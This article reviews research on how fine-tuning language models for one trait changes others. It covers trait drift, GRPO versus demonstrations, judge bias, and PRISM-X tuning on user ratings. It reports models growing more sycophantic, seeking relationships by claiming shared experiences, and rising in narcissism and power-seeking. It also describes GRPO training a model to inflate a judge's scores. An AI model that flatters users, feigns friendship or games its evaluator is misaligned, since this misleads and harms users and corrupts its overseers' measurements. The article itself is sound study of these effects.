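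The researchers suggest that fine-tuning undoes some of a model's earlier chat training. Across the 24 traits, Qwen3.5-9B's drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the model and its base version. This is strong evidence about the direction of drift. But neutral training produced only a fifth to a third of the drift in the table above, so most of the drift seems to depend on something that the trait datasets share and the neutral ones lack. The trait datasets might all contain unusually forceful answers, for instance.

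The model that writes the demonstrations can also affect the trained model's traits. In an earlier experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers from three other models. Its traits moved clearly towards the writer's when the writer was Qwen3-8B or GPT-4.1 mini, but not when it was a Nemotron model. Anyone testing a dataset for side effects should therefore also train on a neutral dataset from the same writer. Otherwise, they could attribute a change to training for cooperation when almost any fine-tuning would have caused it.

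### What GRPO changed

GRPO's side effects differed from those of demonstrations. On the same model, spillover from the two methods correlated at only 0.42. The training method therefore seems to matter more than the choice among these three models, and results for demonstrations are a weak guide to what a single-attribute reward would do. All the single-trait effects quoted above come from demonstrations. The paper shows the corresponding GRPO effects only as colours in a chart for Qwen3.5-9B, so there is no number to compare with the +0.84 for cooperation.

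GRPO's spillover on the other models best predicted its spillover on a given model, with a correlation of 0.63. The spillover from a system prompt on the same model had a correlation of 0.52.

Symmetry was between the two, at 0.56 for GRPO compared with 0.18 for demonstrations. One possible reason is that GRPO trains the model on its own answers. If training only reweights those answers, as in the idealised GPT-2 calculation, training either of two correlated traits also shifts the other. Demonstrations come from another model, and the 50 answers for one trait may contain habits that the 50 for another don't.

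The judge could also create symmetry, because GPT-5.6-luna both supplies the GRPO reward and scores the results. If it gives confident answers higher scores for both narcissism and risk affinity, rewarding either trait will make answers more confident and so raise the measured score for the other. The same judge scored the models trained on demonstrations, but only GRPO trains a model to raise the judge's scores. Using a different judge for the final test would help separate the two explanations.

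### How far to trust the scores

As a partial check, a second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 1,200 of the answers. Its scores correlated with the original ones at 0.92 overall and at 0.69 to 0.95 for individual traits. This makes the main results less likely to be due to one judge's quirks, but two language models may share a bias, and people made only spot checks.

Each combination of trait, method and model was also run only once, so any single figure could change with another random seed. Hunter and colleagues add that their demonstrations never isolate one trait, since any natural answer contains subtle signs of many others. The study therefore can't separate the effects of the data from the model's existing tendencies.

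One study of warmth used questions with checkable answers, which avoids the problem of model judges. According to The Indian Express' *‘Warmer’ AI models are 60% more likely to generate errors*, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute fine-tuned five models to answer more warmly, with instructions to preserve the factual content. The warmer models were 60% more likely to give a wrong answer. The gap in error rates grew to 11.9 percentage points when the user expressed sadness. This study also used supervised fine-tuning, so it supports the findings about demonstrations more than those about GRPO. It partly makes up for the failed runs by showing that making chat models kinder can make them less accurate.

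### Tuning on overall ratings in PRISM-X

A developer might hope to avoid such effects by asking people which answer is better overall. Researchers could test this with the people who had supplied the labels for PRISM, the dataset of personal priorities and ratings from 2023. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) used the PRISM ratings to tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. One version learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and another also learned a small set of input vectors for each user.

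Two years after the original study, 530 of its participants returned and talked to both versions without knowing which was which. They also talked to the untuned model and to a model whose system prompt described them. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the pooled version 4.3 points higher than the untuned model and the personal version 5.8 points higher.

GPT-5.4 then scored the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. Relationship-seeking means acting like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences. Specificity means giving concrete content that fits the user's situation. The last two columns show how many rating points went with one extra point on a trait, with the other three traits held constant:

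| Trait | Change with tuning | Link to ratings | Link after adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.44 | 1.11 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.73 | 2.25 |
| Specificity | +0.46 | 5.68 | 4.88 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The three traits that grew were also the ones people rewarded, and these links remained after adjusting for length. The tuned models wrote 297 more characters per conversation, although every model had a system prompt instruction to keep its answers to about 50 words. Refusals didn't change detectably.

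The increases in the table are somewhat larger than the effect tuning had on Llama. They come from comparing the two tuned models with the untuned model and the model with the personal system prompt combined, and the model with the prompt scored lowest on all three traits that grew. Comparing the tuned models with the untuned model alone would give smaller increases.

Multiplying the change in each trait by that trait's link to ratings gives a rough estimate of how much it added to the tuned models' ratings. Specificity accounts for about 2.2 points, length for 1.9, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7, out of a total advantage of about 7 points over the other two models. If the links are causal, sycophancy and relationship-seeking together produced about a quarter of the advantage.

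These associations may not be entirely causal, because a person who likes a model may talk to it in a way that draws out friendlier answers. Kirk and colleagues found that users' sycophancy predicted more sycophancy in the model's next answer. The first answers avoid this problem because every model replies to the same prompt. Among those answers, one extra point of sycophancy raised the odds that a participant chose the answer by 15%, or 10% after adjusting for length. For relationship-seeking, the same adjustment reduced the increase from 17% to 7%, which was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that people reward relationship-seeking in itself is therefore weaker than the table suggests.

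People can also give high ratings to answers that serve them badly. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes experiments with 2,405 participants, published in *Science*. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict, yet users preferred such models. A rating given straight after a conversation can't reflect whether the user later apologises.

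### Do overall labels avoid side effects?

Overall labels offer some protection because someone judging overall quality can reject an answer that is cooperative but harmful. With single-attribute labels, correlations and drift determine the other attributes, which may be how training on plain facts gave reward models a political lean. Overall labels can also improve a useful trait that no instruction named, as the growth in specificity in PRISM-X shows.

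But this protection covers only faults that labellers notice and dislike. Flattery can be pleasant to read, so overall labels may encourage it, while a labeller asked only about factual accuracy would have no reason to reward it. A developer who wants the model to give good advice would count the resulting sycophancy as an off-target effect, but one who wants high ratings would not.

The changes in PRISM-X weren't clearly smaller than those from single-trait training either. Relationship-seeking rose by about 0.6 standard deviations and sycophancy by about 0.35, based on the variation that Kirk and colleagues report. Both are within the range of the spillovers from demonstrations, though the scales are only loosely comparable.

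So training on overall labels seems to change the side effects without removing them. PRISM-X measured too few traits to show how many others changed. In the 24-trait study, sycophancy tended to rise with narcissism, power-seeking and claims of superintelligence, none of which PRISM-X measured. Hunter and colleagues have released their test questions, so anyone with access to the PRISM-X models could check whether training on people's overall ratings raised those traits too.
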